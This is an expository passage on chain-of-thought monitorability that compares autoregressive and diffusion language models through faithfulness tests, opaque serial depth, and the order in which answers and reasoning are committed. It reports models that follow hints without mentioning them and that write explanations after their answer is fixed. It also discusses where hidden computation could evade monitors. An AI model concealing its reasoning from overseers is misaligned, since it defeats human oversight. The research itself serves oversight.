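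If editing a model's chain of thought changes its answer, the model was using the edited text. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret. Suppose a researcher changes "12 - 5 = 7" to "12 - 5 = 8" and the model still answers 7. It may have ignored the subtraction because it already had the answer, or it may have used the written reasoning and corrected the mistake.

Ye, Wong and colleagues (a different team from the developers of Dream) measured the effect of errors more finely in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026). They corrupted one step of a correct chain, deleted every later step, and measured how far the model's confidence in the right answer fell. The deletion stops the model from repairing the error in writing, though it could still do so internally.

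Their measure of confidence, LD, is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the best wrong one, divided by a constant that makes different models comparable. The score for a corrupted chain is the percentage of this margin that the model loses:

NLDD = 100 × (LD with the original chain − LD with the corrupted chain) / |LD with the original chain|

If the margin falls from 4 to 1, the score is 75. If it rises from 4 to 6, the score is −50, which means the model favoured the correct answer more strongly after the researchers damaged its reasoning.

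The tests covered three small models, each with under 10 billion parameters, on 100 problems per task. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-Coder both scored above 96, which indicates that their answers depended heavily on the written steps. On logic puzzles, Llama scored 84.3 and DeepSeek-Coder 20.6. Gemma 2 scored −52.5 on the same puzzles, although it got 99% of them right. For Gemma, the written logic was apparently unnecessary and may even have been a distraction.

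Ye and colleagues also tested where in the chain an error does the most damage. The effect peaked about 70–85% of the way through, at step 5 of 6 on the arithmetic problems. Corrupting later steps had little effect or a negative one. They interpret this as a point where the model switches from reasoning to formatting an answer it has already reached. However, each corrupted chain also lacks all the steps that followed the error, so the test can't separate the effect of the error from that of the missing text.

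The same model can depend on its written steps for one task and hardly at all for another. A single faithfulness score would average over these cases, and a fair comparison with diffusion models has to test both kinds of model on the same tasks.

### When the answer stops changing

Another approach tracks the model's answer as the reasoning gets longer. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (Datta, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the researchers had a model write its full chain of thought. They then cut this reasoning off after each sentence in turn and had the model answer immediately. They also recorded its answer with no reasoning.

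For the pens question, the successive answers might be 8, 8, 7, 7, 7. The last change is from 8 to 7, so nothing the model wrote after that point changed the answer it would have given. The answers often changed for a sentence or two and then changed back, so Datta and colleagues also calculated smoothed results, which count a new answer only if it lasts for several sentences.

The main results are for Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model. Across four kinds of task, its answer changed on only 32% of the questions. When the answer did change, the model wrote another 760 tokens on average after the last change. The smoothed results differed between tasks.

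| Task | Qwen3-4B: answer changed | Qwen3-4B: share of reasoning after the last change | GPT-OSS-20B, high effort: answer changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems with numeric answers | 76.5% | 52% | 85.4% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 33.0% | 43% | 36.4% |
| Writing a search query | 37.0% | 45% | 2.7% |
| Choosing a tool from a list | 1.2% | 57% | 3.9% |

On the maths problems, both models usually reached a different answer from the one they gave without reasoning, or changed it along the way. When the models had to choose a tool, reasoning almost never made a difference. The sample included half as many maths problems as questions of each other kind, which lowers the overall average. Datta and colleagues found no consistent trend with model size.

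The answers changed more often on much harder questions, including problems from AIME 2026 (a school mathematics competition) and Humanity's Last Exam (a collection of expert-level questions). Even so, about 32% to 67% of the reasoning came after the last change.

If the later text is redundant, stopping early should barely lower accuracy. Datta and colleagues tested this with a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) to predict whether the current answer will match the final one. They stopped the reasoning once the probe's confidence was high enough. On Qwen3-4B, this saved about 500 tokens per question and lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. On the maths problems, saving 1,000 tokens lowered accuracy by about four points. The activations therefore contain a usable sign that the answer has settled,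 which a reader of the text doesn't have. Boppana and colleagues (2026), whose work Young cites, also used probes and found that a model's answer is often settled early, although the model keeps writing.

The evidence does not quite justify calling this an early decision. The test for multiple-choice questions records only the most likely option. A model could give B a probability of 35% at first and 99% after a long argument, and the test would count its answer as unchanged. Some of the later text may also be a check that would have changed the answer if it had found a mistake. Even a random first guess among four options would match the final answer a quarter of the time.

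A long chain of thought in an autoregressive model can include hundreds of tokens that don't affect the answer, and the text doesn't mark where they begin. So a diffusion model settling on its answer early isn't enough to show that its reasoning is less faithful than an autoregressive model's. Diffusion would have an advantage only if it made it easier to see when the answer settles. To find that point in a chain of thought, Datta and colleagues had to restart the model after every sentence.

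### When a model has to write its working down

Von Arx and colleagues at METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, argued in August 2025 that reasoning text can be informative even when it is unfaithful. The wrong subtraction in the pens example, for instance, reveals the teacher's note.

Chain of thought is most informative when a task needs more dependent operations than a transformer can do in one pass, because the model then has to write out intermediate results, which a monitor can read. On easy tasks the model can reach an answer without writing these out, so the text may omit them.

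Most hint tests use hints that are very easy to follow. A model can copy an answer from a professor's note in a single pass, so its failure to mention the note doesn't mean that it could hide a long calculation. In a separate paper from July 2025, Emmons and colleagues compared easy hints with hints that take work to use. Dhoot's *Where does hint following and concealment arise* describes a replication with eleven models. The models readily followed simple hints, including wrong ones, without having to write about them. When a hint required computation, they wrote the computation out in the chain of thought.

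In the pens example, a note might give the answer as the remainder of a long division instead of stating it. A model that used this hint would probably have to work through the division. A reader who found the division in the model's reasoning about pens would know that something other than the question had influenced the answer, even if the model never mentioned the note.

The results on altered reasoning fit this argument. Altering Qwen3-4B's reasoning usually changed its answer on maths problems but almost never changed which tool it chose. Llama and DeepSeek-Coder depended on their written steps for arithmetic. But even when a model needs some of its written steps, much of the rest may not affect the answer. On the maths problems, about half of Qwen3-4B's reasoning came after its last change of answer. Guan and colleagues nevertheless report in *Monitoring Monitorability* that leading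 models are generally but not perfectly monitorable, and that longer reasoning is typically easier to monitor.

This argument has two limits. First, it applies to the steps a model needs, but not to its reasons for taking them. A model that has to write out a plan for a long task doesn't have to write out why it chose that plan. Second, many harmful actions take little reasoning. Picking the option that an automatic grader has marked as correct takes no more reasoning than following the professor.

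If a diffusion model's denoising record revealed more than ordinary chain of thought only on easy tasks, it would still be useful. But ordinary chain of thought would be at least as informative on hard tasks, where monitors rely on it most.

### Harder problems without written working

Recent models can do more without writing, so they have to write down less. In December 2026, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening. It was published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models before their release.

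One test gives models maths problems without letting them write out any working. The researchers rate each problem by how long a strong competition student would need to solve it. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems rated at about 40 minutes, while no model tested earlier had got beyond about 6 minutes.

The ratings describe how hard the problems are for people, not how many steps a model takes. A student might spend half an hour looking for an idea that a model recognizes at once from its training data. So the result means that GPT-6 Astra no longer needs visible working for many problems that once required it, but not that it can hide any 40-minute piece of reasoning. GSM8K, the arithmetic set used in many diffusion studies, is far easier than competition maths, so success on it is weak evidence about whether a strong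 model needs to write anything down.

AISI had expected a decline. In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) warned that the foundations of AI oversight were likely to erode without intervention. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind the December findings, concludes that some of the relevant properties are weakening faster than its authors had expected.

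OpenAI's researchers looked for the causes. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026), they found that models reason better without visible text when the base model, the version that exists before any fine-tuning, has lower perplexity. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp( −(1/L) · Σ log p(token i | earlier tokens) )

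where L is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 10 means that, on average, the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely ones. Developers try to lower perplexity because it usually makes a model more capable in general. If lower perplexity also lets a model do more without writing, monitoring gets harder as a side effect of ordinary progress. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence for the link and urges all the leading developers to publish their own figures.

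OpenAI calls the ability to reason without visible text an imperfect proxy for monitorability. A model that can solve a problem without writing may still write out its working because its training encourages it to. The text would then remain useful to a monitor, but only while the model kept writing out its working. OpenAI still expects chains of thought to become harder to monitor as models get more capable, and both OpenAI and AISI report that models are gaining more control over what they write in them.

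Google DeepMind has also acknowledged that its Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than earlier versions, 凤凰网 reports, and OpenAI has reported a marked fall in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra. AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly for misbehaviour that is hard to conceal or requires long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the decline will reverse on its own.

Sources disagree somewhat about how much a model's design contributes. OpenAI's study found that some architectural changes improve reasoning without visible text. GPT-6 Astra uses recurrent depth, which means it runs some of its layers repeatedly before writing a token, so it can do more dependent operations between tokens. This should reduce its need for written working. But according to the commentary *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI attributes the fall in Astra's monitorability to greater capability, not recurrent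 depth. The commentary accepts that capability explains a large part of the fall.

A diffusion model also runs the same network repeatedly before its text is final. Unlike a model with recurrent depth, it produces a canvas of tokens after every pass, but the next pass may use information that those tokens don't contain.

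## How much computation passes between readable states

In DiffusionGemma, that extra information is in the self-conditioning vectors, which a person can't read directly. If these vectors contain reasoning that the tokens lack, the model could carry out a long argument over as many as 48 denoising steps without the argument appearing in the text. An autoregressive transformer can do less reasoning without producing text, because information moves through its layers in one direction and a result from a late layer can return to the first layer only as a token.

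*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes a measure of how much computation a model can do between readable states. This measure, opaque serial depth, is the length of the longest chain of sequential computation that passes through no state a person can read.

### Counting sequential operations

Brown-Cohen and colleagues break a network down into a circuit of simple operations. Each operation either combines two numbers, for instance by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function to one number. The depth of the circuit is the number of operations on the longest path from an input to an output. Counting layers would be simpler, but it isn't always clear what counts as a layer, and some layers do more sequential work than others.

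Operations that can run at the same time add only one to the depth. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions, but the depth is 3, because a circuit can add four pairs at once, then two pairs, then the last pair. The calculation in the pens example, 3 × 4 − 5, has a depth of 2, because the subtraction needs the result of the multiplication.

Their worked example is a network with one input, two layers of four units each, and one output. Each unit in the two layers adds up its weighted inputs and replaces a negative total with zero.

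| Part of the network | Operations on the longest path | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | Multiply, replace negatives | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Second layer | Multiply, add four numbers, replace negatives | 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 |
| Output | Multiply, add four numbers | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| Whole network | | 9 |

Suppose this network runs 12 times in a row, each time taking its previous output as its next input. The longest path then has 12 × 9 = 108 operations. If a person can read every output, the longest unreadable stretch is a single run, so the opaque serial depth is 9. If only the final output is readable, the depth is 108.

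Strictly, a network's depth is the depth of the shallowest circuit of manageable size that gives the same outputs. Nobody has a practical way to find that circuit for a large model, so researchers calculate an upper bound on depth from the model's code. For Google's Gemma 3 models, an automatic calculator gave bounds about 28% higher than those Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated by hand.

A model with a large depth has room for hidden sequential reasoning but may not use it. Depth is also an imperfect guide to what a model can do without written reasoning. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has said that the depth of the company's frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Yet in tests described in *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth*, where neither model used written reasoning, Astra could follow arithmetic chains about seven times as long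 as GPT-4 could, possibly with the help of statistical shortcuts.

### From 1.1 to 28.6 times Gemma 4

Engels and colleagues used the calculator to compare DiffusionGemma with the Gemma 4 model it came from, at a context length of 256,000 tokens. They treated prompts and finished text as readable for both models. DiffusionGemma's count of computation between readable states therefore restarts with each canvas, and the result depends on what a person can read between denoising steps.

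| Model | States that count as readable | Upper bound on depth | Relative to Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | Every token | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma | Finished canvases only | 608,016 | 28.6 |
| DiffusionGemma | Everything passed between steps | 23,571 | 1.1 |

The figure of 608,016 is a worst case, calculated for all 48 denoising steps, but DiffusionGemma usually stops after 12 to 16. If every step adds the same depth, the two DiffusionGemma figures imply about 12,400 per step. A typical canvas would then have an opaque serial depth of roughly 160,000 to 210,000, still about 8 to 10 times Gemma 4's.

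These ratios are rough. Both models send each token to a few specialized subnetworks, and the code sorts the tokens into groups to make this faster. The calculator counts the sorting as sequential work, which inflates the figures for both models, even though the sorting doesn't affect the output. In a theoretical estimate that leaves out the sorting, DiffusionGemma's depth is about the other model's depth multiplied by the number of denoising steps.

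The canvas consists of ordinary tokens, though some are noise, so whether the right figure is closer to 1.1 or 28.6 depends mainly on the self-conditioning vectors.

### Cutting the vectors down to a few tokens

In principle, a self-conditioning vector can blend every token in the vocabulary, and small differences among thousands of unlikely tokens could carry information that no reader would notice. Engels and colleagues removed most of this information to test whether the model needs it.

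At every position and after every step, the researchers kept the probabilities of the few most likely tokens, spread the remaining probability evenly over the rest of the vocabulary, and computed the vector from the altered probabilities. They kept either a fixed number of tokens or every token above a probability cutoff, depending on the version of the test.

Suppose that, at the last position in the pens example, the model gives "7" a probability of 60%, "8" 30% and "6" 2%, and thousands of other tokens share the remaining 8%. With a cutoff of 3%, "7" and "8" keep their probabilities, and the other 10% is split equally among all other tokens, including "6". This 10% adds almost the same direction to the vector whichever unlikely tokens the model gave more probability to, so it no longer distinguishes between them. A 3% cutoff keeps at most 33 tokens, and usually far fewer when the model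 is confident.

Engels and colleagues tested the altered model on programming tasks, competition maths and graduate-level science questions, and let it write out its reasoning. Keeping the top 8 tokens, or all tokens with probability above 3%, was enough to match the unaltered model's scores. Keeping fewer tokens tended to lower them.

This is good evidence that DiffusionGemma rarely needs the unlikely tokens for its reasoning, because the researchers removed them at every position and step at once. The test may exaggerate the importance of these tokens, since the model never saw such evenly spread probabilities in training and some of the loss under harsher cuts could come from the unfamiliar input.

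However, the altered vectors still contain the exact probabilities of the tokens that remain. A model could in theory store information in the difference between 60% and 61%. The unlikely tokens could also matter on a few problems without noticeably changing the average score, and Engels and colleagues list the search for such problems as future work.

### What the remaining tokens were

Reducing a vector to eight tokens makes it readable only if those tokens mean something to a reader. Engels and colleagues therefore generated responses to 800 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Each response could have up to 1,024 tokens, or four canvases. They turned off early stopping so that every canvas went through all 48 steps, and then sorted the leading tokens at each position and step into five categories:

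- **Final token:** the token that ended up at that position.
- **Adjacent token:** a token that ended up within 10 positions on either side.
- **Similar to final:** one of the 50 tokens closest in meaning to the final one, judged by the vectors that represent them.
- **Similar to adjacent:** a token similar in the same way to one that ended up nearby.
- **Other:** anything else, which they counted as unreadable.

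With the 3% cutoff, more than 85% of the tokens fell into the first four categories, even at the earliest steps. Most of what the model passes on therefore consists of guesses at words it will write, sometimes placed a few positions away from where they will go.

The top-8 rule left many more tokens in the last category, especially at late steps. By then the model often assigns almost all the probability to one token, and the other seven are close to arbitrary. Those seven may be noise, but Engels and colleagues can't rule out that they carry reasoning. The 3% cutoff avoids the problem because it drops them without lowering performance.

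The categories are fairly broad. Each of the 21 tokens in range has 50 neighbours, so up to about 1,050 different guesses could count as similar. That is only 0.4% of the vocabulary, so a random rare token would seldom match, but commas and common words could easily match by accident.

The test may also count an early guess as similar to the final token when a monitor would care about the difference. For example, if the model first guesses "8" for the number of pens and later writes "7", the two may count as similar because both are digits. The test therefore supports the view that the vectors are mostly readable, but it doesn't establish that the finished text contains everything useful in them.

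The uncategorized tokens may still be readable. In *How transparent is DiffusionGemma and why it matters*, a summary of the audit, Engels, McDougall and colleagues suggest that some could be guesses at a different wording of the sentence or intermediate results that the model uses and then drops.

### One token per position

Other researchers repeated the experiment in August 2026 and looked at why harsher cuts hurt performance. The altered model often repeated the same token without ever reaching an answer. This suggested that the cuts had disrupted the sampler rather than removed information needed to solve the problem.

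They then made the sampler more cautious. They raised the maximum number of denoising steps from 48 to 96 and the temperature range from 0.8–0.4 to 1.0–0.5, and they lowered the entropy budget from 0.1 to 0.02 so that the model accepted fewer uncertain tokens at each step. With these settings, the model kept most of its performance even when the vector at each position contained only the top token.

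A single token per position is much easier to read than a blend of eight. The result strengthens the case that ordinary maths and science problems don't depend on hidden information in the vectors. But the cautious sampler also gives the model more steps, which could make up for having less information in each one. The experiment shows that DiffusionGemma can work with one token per position, but not that it doesn't use the others when it runs normally.

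### When the less likely tokens matter

The same researchers looked for tasks where the model does use the less likely tokens. In one task, they asked DiffusionGemma to pick a letter between A and W and then write the letter three places later in the alphabet. The model usually chose G and answered J.

Partway through denoising, they raised the probability of another letter, such as H, in the first position. They kept the increase small enough that G remained the top candidate, so anyone reading only the top tokens would not have seen the change. In the example with H, the model's answer changed one step later from J to K, which is three places after H. Across many trials, raising the probability of a letter mainly affected the letter three places after it.

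They also raised several letters at once, and the matching answers all responded together more often than chance would predict, so the model can apply the same shift to several candidates in parallel. This ability seems narrow, because they found no significant effect when the task was to multiply a letter's position by three or take an absolute value. Shifting may be a special case because a network can shift a blend of letters with one simple operation, much as adding 3 to an average of numbers gives the same result as adding 3 to each number before averaging.

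In the letter task, the researchers had added the extra probabilities themselves. To find a case where the model produced such probabilities on its own, they asked it for a word-level palindrome, a sentence whose words read the same in either direction. For the first few steps, the canvas showed "All leaves fall when leaves fall all", which isn't quite a palindrome. During those steps, the probabilities of the words in "All for one and one for all" rose from almost zero until that sentence replaced the first one.

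A reader who saw only the top tokens would see one sentence suddenly replace another, but the saved probabilities show the replacement building up over several steps. When the researchers removed the probabilities of the second sentence's words early enough, the replacement didn't happen, so these words had helped cause it while they were still less likely than the top tokens.

Such cases were hard to find, and in each one the vector contained a recognizable blend of tokens. The researchers found no complex reasoning in the vectors that a reader couldn't follow. But these cases do show that a record of only the top tokens can omit a cause of the final text.

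### What repeated passes can compute

LLaDA and Dream pass only tokens and masks from one step to the next, without self-conditioning vectors, so their opaque serial depth is that of a single pass if the tokens are readable. Both models can still do a great deal of sequential work.

Svete and Sabharwal prove that an idealized masked diffusion model can compute exactly the same things in a given number of denoising steps as a padded looped transformer can in the same number of loops. Such a transformer runs the same layers repeatedly before it answers, and the padding gives it blank positions for intermediate work.

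However, the diffusion model needs more positions to store the same information. A looped transformer passes on a whole vector at each position, while a masked diffusion model can pass on only one token. If the vector has D numbers, the proof gives the diffusion model about D times as many positions.

A diffusion model can perform the same computation as a looped transformer while putting every intermediate result on the canvas. But the extra tokens stand in for vectors, and the proof doesn't require them to make sense to a person. If training pushed a model towards using tokens this way, people wouldn't be able to understand the canvas even though it would consist of ordinary words.

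The number of denoising steps determines which problems the model can solve. If that number stays fixed as the input grows, the model can solve only problems that an ordinary transformer can solve in a single pass. If it grows with the logarithm of the input length, the model can solve any problem that requires only tracking which of a fixed set of states a system is in.

Given five cups and a list of 1,000 instructions for rearranging them, a diffusion model can find the final arrangement in ten steps. The first step combines instructions 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on, all at once, and each later step combines the results in pairs. According to Svete and Sabharwal, a model that writes one token at a time needs a number of steps proportional to the length of the list. Assuming a widely accepted conjecture in complexity theory, they prove that chain of thought can't solve all such problems in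 logarithmically many steps. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) similarly contrasts written reasoning, which is inherently sequential, with reasoning in hidden vectors, which can run in parallel.

In the cups example, a readable canvas could also be harder to follow than ordinary chain of thought. A left-to-right solution might give the arrangement after every instruction, so a reader could check it line by line. The diffusion canvas would contain hundreds of partial results about different parts of the list. A reader could check each one, but would also have to work out which results depended on which.

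Researchers widely expect parallel work to bring no comparable gain on some problems, such as computing the output of a general logic circuit or solving a linear program. Svete and Sabharwal conclude that ordinary chain of thought solves these problems more efficiently.

All these results concern what a model could do with the right parameters. The proofs assume the model chooses positions ideally and can go back to tokens it has already written. Svete and Sabharwal note that the planning their proofs use may be hard for transformers to learn, and that few experiments have tested the predicted advantages.

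### Work at positions that are still masked

Other positions can use what the network computes at a masked position, even though the canvas shows no text there. In *Reasoning with Latent Tokens in Diffusion Language Models*, He, Welleck and Fried call masked positions latent tokens because the model works on them without writing anything.

To measure how much masked positions help, the researchers trained two kinds of small model on logic puzzles. One was an ordinary masked diffusion model. In the other, a masked position could use information from written tokens but not from other masked positions.

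| Puzzle | Masked positions share information | They don't |
|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 80.2% | 68.1% |
| Zebra (matching people to attributes from a list of clues) | 96.9% | 71.5% |

They also trained a model that let them choose how many latent tokens to use at each step. Using more tokens improved accuracy in most of the settings they tried.

The extra positions help because the model has learned to predict their contents. The researchers showed this with autoregressive models on large Sudoku boards. Adding positions improved the model's boards when it was trained to predict many future tokens at once, but made them worse when it was trained only on the next token.

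Predicting many future tokens also raised an autoregressive model's accuracy on ordinary Sudoku puzzles from 5.5% to 53.6%, even though the model still wrote strictly from left to right. So this kind of unseen work isn't unique to diffusion, and a developer could add it to an autoregressive model without changing how its output looks.

When the canvas in the pens example reads "□ - □ = □", the model may be using its prediction for each missing number to improve the others. The saved probabilities would show those predictions, but not necessarily everything else the network computed at those positions.

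Opaque serial depth doesn't count the work on each unwritten token separately, because the model processes these tokens in parallel within one pass. Two models can have the same depth even if one works on a single unwritten token and the other on 256. A low depth limits how long a hidden chain of reasoning can be, but not how much a model can compute in parallel.

### Should a blend of tokens count as readable?

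*An operationalization of opaque serial depth*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, proposes a stricter test of what is readable. Roughly, an intermediate state has to consist of ordinary tokens whose meanings come from training on text, code or other material that people can understand. Training also must not treat those tokens as continuous numbers to adjust to help later steps.

LLaDA and Dream meet these conditions, so Redwood Research gives them a low depth. DiffusionGemma doesn't, because it takes as input a weighted blend of token vectors, which doesn't occur in ordinary text. This rule therefore multiplies its depth by the number of denoising steps, regardless of what an experiment later finds in the vectors.

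Brown-Cohen and colleagues are more willing to accept blends. They argue that a state is likely to be readable if training pushed it towards human text and applied little pressure in any other direction. They think a blend can meet this standard when the model still reasons in tokens and its training hasn't changed, although a reader has many more possibilities to consider.

They apply the same argument to the drafts of diffusion models. Training usually runs the network only once on each damaged text, so it doesn't reward the network for producing a draft that will be useful at a later step. They therefore rank diffusion drafts as slightly more likely to be readable than the chain of thought of reasoning models, which developers have also trained to reach correct answers. This advantage would disappear if developers trained a diffusion model over many steps at once, or rewarded whole runs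 for their final answers, as Huang and colleagues did with LLaDA.

The two groups want partly different things from the measure. Redwood Research wants a rule that developers can apply to a design before they train the model, whereas the experiments on DiffusionGemma require a finished model. Those experiments are better evidence about DiffusionGemma itself than a general rule is, and they support the lower figure of about 1.1. They are much weaker evidence about a future model with the same design but different training.

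Engels and colleagues similarly say that their results rely heavily on specific choices in DiffusionGemma's design and training, including the step that ties the vectors to token vectors. Large amounts of reinforcement learning on final answers could make the vectors much harder to read. Redwood Research thinks this kind of analysis is worthwhile but doubts that it can fully replace readable reasoning, and predicts that it will work less well on larger models.

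Even when diffusion models pass on only tokens, Redwood Research expects their reasoning to be substantially less legible than ordinary chain of thought, because they work on the whole passage at once and their drafts may look garbled. It considered a stricter version of its measure that would count a state as readable only if the model had written a small number of tokens, such as a sentence, in that pass. Under that version, LLaDA and Dream could have a high depth too.

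### Why readable snapshots don't make a readable process

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a draft that contains "The answer is 8", followed by one that contains "The answer is 7". As with DiffusionGemma's count of square numbers, a reader can see that the model's best guess changed but can't tell why from the drafts.

An ordinary chain of thought can also leave out the real reason, but it often contains an explanation because the model learned from people who wrote their reasons down. For example, "There are 12 pens to start with, so 5 fewer leaves 7" describes a process as well as a result. A diffusion model's drafts may also contain explanations, but the series of drafts doesn't show why the model changed something from one draft to the next.

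Text order also makes an autoregressive model easier to inspect, because each token can influence only later ones. A 256-token passage has 32,640 such possible influences. In a DiffusionGemma canvas of the same length, influence can run in any direction, so there are 65,536 possible influences per step and about 786,000 over 12 steps. Most won't matter for any particular answer, but the ones that do can't be identified from the drafts.

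Separate probabilities for each position also don't show how the model's word choices depend on each other. For example, the record might show "They" and "She" as equally likely at one position, and "sell" and "sells" as equally likely at the next. The model may be choosing between "They sell" and "She sells", or it may not yet have connected the two choices, and the recorded probabilities would be the same either way. With two candidates at each of ten positions, there are 1,024 possible combinations, and the record doesn't show which of them the model treats as plausible.

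Low opaque serial depth makes it easier to locate the computation behind a change from one draft to the next. If a person can read everything that passes between steps, that computation must have happened in a single pass of the network. But a single pass still involves thousands of sequential operations, which researchers need other tools to inspect. Engels and colleagues had trouble with the logit lens, which translates a network's intermediate activations into the tokens they most resemble. The August researchers had more success with probes, which they trained to detect 56 concepts in Gemma 4's activations. Most of these probes also worked on DiffusionGemma.

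Engels and colleagues conclude from the audit that DiffusionGemma's individual states are largely readable, but that its process is harder to reconstruct than a comparable autoregressive model's.

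## The order in which answers and reasoning appear

A researcher can easily recover the order in which the model committed its tokens by logging the denoising step at which the sampler fills each position. Someone checking the model's reasoning would mainly use this log to find out whether the model committed the answer before or after the reasoning that leads up to it in the finished text.

### A total written before its working

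*Rethinking Reasoning with Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Horvitz, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from LLaDA. The problem is to find the price of 16 glasses when a glass costs 5 dollars but every second glass costs 60% of that. The correct answer is 64 dollars, because eight glasses at 5 dollars cost 40 and eight at 3 dollars cost 24. LLaDA had 128 positions to fill. At each step the sampler could fill any of them, and it chose the one with the most certain prediction.

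| Step | On the canvas by this step |
|---|---|
| 2 | An end-of-text token |
| 10 | The last line, "Solution: 48", and an 8 just before it |
| 20 | The sum 30 + 18 = 48 |
| 40 | The words that introduce this sum, and an 18 at the end of the line above |
| 127 | The complete text |

The finished text looks like ordinary working with careless mistakes. It lists 8 glasses at full price, but calculates their cost as 5 × 6 = 30 dollars. It then gives the reduced price as 3.60 dollars, calculates 3.60 × 5 = 18 dollars, and adds the two amounts. Anyone marking it would probably conclude that these mistakes led to the wrong total.

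The record shows the opposite order. The model wrote the 48 first, then the 30 and the 18, and the multiplications last. Both multiplications are correct (6 × 5 is 30 and 5 × 3.6 is 18), but their factors don't fit the question. The model seems to have generated these factors to produce the amounts already on the canvas.

The diffusion model's log was enough to make researchers suspect that the answer didn't depend on the reasoning, though only an experiment could confirm it. With an autoregressive model, they would have had to interrupt the reasoning to find this out.

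### How often the answer comes first

*Answer First, Reason Later* measures how common this is. It defines an order gap for each response:

order gap = median step of the answer's tokens − median step of the reasoning before it

Both steps are expressed as fractions of the whole run. If the model commits its answer at step 100 of 500 and the median reasoning token at step 250, the gap is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3. A response with a negative gap is called "answer-first". This definition is fairly loose, because the model may have committed almost half of its reasoning tokens before it commits the answer.

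The researchers compared three rules for which positions the sampler may fill. The model itself stayed the same.

- **Unrestricted:** any masked position.
- **Frontier gating:** only the 16 positions starting at the leftmost mask.
- **Semi-autoregressive:** only the current one of LLaDA's usual 32-position blocks.

One experiment tested LLaDA on 1,069 arithmetic problems from GSM8K with a canvas of 512 positions. One prompt specified only how to word the final answer, and the other added "Let's think step by step".

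| Prompt | Answer-first, unrestricted | Accuracy, unrestricted | Accuracy, frontier gating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the answer only | 15.9% | 76.9% | 82.5% |
| With the step-by-step instruction | 24.5% | 74.3% | 83.2% |

LLaDA wrote out its reasoning in almost all responses, with or without the instruction, but the instruction made it more likely to commit its answer before most of that reasoning. A developer who adds such an instruction to make a model's thinking visible could therefore get more explanations written after the answer was already fixed.

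With the first prompt, frontier gating corrected 59.5% of the wrong answers that had appeared before the reasoning, but only 16.4% of the other wrong answers. This suggests that early answers caused some of the errors, though the questions that lead to early answers may also differ in other ways.

Answers came first much more often on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. With a 512-position canvas, 73.9% of LLaDA's unrestricted responses were answer-first. The model typically committed the answer 23% of the way through the run and the middle reasoning token 50% of the way through. Frontier gating raised accuracy from 27.5% to 35.6%.

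These figures depend heavily on the length of the canvas. At 512 positions, LLaDA wrote 77% of its reasoning after the answer in the median response. At 1,024 positions the median fell to 2%, though in more than 40% of responses it still wrote at least a tenth of the reasoning after the answer. The longer canvas also reduced the benefit of gating from 8.1 percentage points to 0.4. On a short canvas, LLaDA tended to fix its answer early and then write the reasoning in the space around it. With gating, it did about as well on 512 positions as it did without gating on 1,024.

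Dream's median response, by contrast, had only 2% of the reasoning after the answer, even on the short canvases. Dream began as an autoregressive model, which may explain why it tends to write the answer last, but it also differs from LLaDA in architecture and training data.

### Why the order affects accuracy

In theory, the order of writing need not matter. *Generation Order and Parallel Decoding in Masked Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that a model with perfect predictions, writing one token at a time, would produce the same distribution of texts in any order. For two tokens a and b, this is the familiar rule

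p(a) · p(b | a) = p(b) · p(a | b)

Real models predict an answer less accurately from the question alone than from the question and its working, so they lose accuracy when they fix the answer too early. A perfect model could write the answer first and be right just as often.

*Answer First, Reason Later* also tests this directly. The researchers turned 640 GSM8K problems into multiple-choice questions and reserved one position on the canvas for the answer letter. They stopped the sampler from filling that position until about halfway through the run. For comparison, they blocked a reasoning token that would otherwise have appeared at about the same time as the answer.

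| Model | No delay | Reasoning token delayed | Answer delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 86.7% | 87.5% | 90.0% |
| Dream | 55.3% | 55.8% | 69.7% |

Holding back the answer helped both models more than holding back a reasoning token. This may be because the answer completes the solution, or only because it influences the rest of the text more than the reasoning token did. The researchers didn't compare the answer with other influential tokens.

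Dream usually wrote its answers late on MATH-500, but when it had a labelled slot for the answer, it committed the answer after about two steps. Many applications ask models to fill in forms or fixed fields, so a diffusion model that seems to reason before answering in free text may not do so in those applications.

### Blocks, temperature and end-of-text tokens

Horvitz and colleagues measured how much block length affects the order in which the sampler fills positions. They ran LLaDA and Dream on 500 GSM8K problems, with 128 positions and one token per step, and logged how often the sampler filled the leftmost masked position.

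| Model | Sampler | Filled the leftmost mask | Average step of the answer | Tokens written | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | Left to right | 100% | 84 | 115 | 79.0% |
| LLaDA | Blocks of 32 | 47% | 83 | 112 | 76.8% |
| LLaDA | No blocks | 41% | 17 | 75 | 53.4% |
| Dream | Left to right | 100% | 78 | 105 | 76.4% |
| Dream | Blocks of 32 | 52% | 76 | 103 | 77.6% |
| Dream | No blocks | 73% | 19 | 24 | 34.2% |

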